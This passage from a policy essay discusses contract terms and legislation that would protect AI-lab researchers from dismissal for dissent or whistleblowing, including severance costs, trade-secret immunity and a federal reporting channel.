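The most serious objection to this wording is that, if employment is still at will, the company could avoid the redraft's limits on misconduct dismissals by giving no reason or calling the dismissal a restructuring. The exception for dissent would still apply, because it forbids the company to dismiss an employee for dissent under any label. California courts enforce such limits as far as their wording goes, as *Guz v. Bechtel* shows, so the exception should be in the signed contract and override any at-will disclaimer. The employee would still have to show that her dissent contributed to the dismissal, which is hard if the company has given no reason.

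The company can reduce this problem by making unexplained dismissals expensive. Suppose it promised severance equal to a year's vesting, or $600,000 for the hypothetical researcher, instead of $100,000. Her expected cost of speaking up would fall from $60,000 to $35,000, provided the payment didn't reduce what she could win in court. Managers would also need a better reason to ask for her dismissal, which might make it less likely. The company could still dismiss a critic if it was willing to pay.

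### What companies can do alone and what needs legislation

Companies can adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for a new law.

| Safeguard | Can a company adopt it alone? | What legislation could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow grounds, written particulars and a chance to answer | Yes | The same minimum at every developer |
| Outside review and board approval | Yes | Penalties for ignoring them |
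| Protection for vested shares | Yes | A ban on forfeiture as punishment for a report |
| A burden of proof that favours the employee | Mostly | Certainty that courts will apply it |
| No compulsory arbitration | Yes | A general ban, which would probably have to come from Congress |
| Permission to share information with evaluators | Yes, for its own secrets | Protection for staff who warn an evaluator without permission |
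| Protection from trade secret claims when warning the government of a lawful danger | Partly, by promising not to sue | Immunity that also covers other companies' secrets |
| A public body that must act on warnings | No | The body and its powers |

An individual researcher can also ask for some of these terms when she is hired, as senior executives often do. A company competing for her may agree, but junior staff have less bargaining power.

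A company can permit its staff to reveal its own secrets, but not those of a customer or chip supplier. LawAI notes that people who wrongfully disclose trade secrets can face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and only legislators can extend the federal immunity to warnings about dangers that involve no illegal conduct.

Voluntary promises also depend on the company's continued commitment, whereas a statute would bind developers regardless. New management could offer weaker contracts to the next group of recruits, and a developer that wanted to silence its staff would never have adopted the safeguards at all.

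LawAI also recommends that any federal law create a formal way to report AI risks, such as a hotline or a government office. It suggests this would partly address companies' concerns about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made through that channel. But a law that narrow would not protect a researcher who had warned METR, so she would still depend on her employer's own rules.
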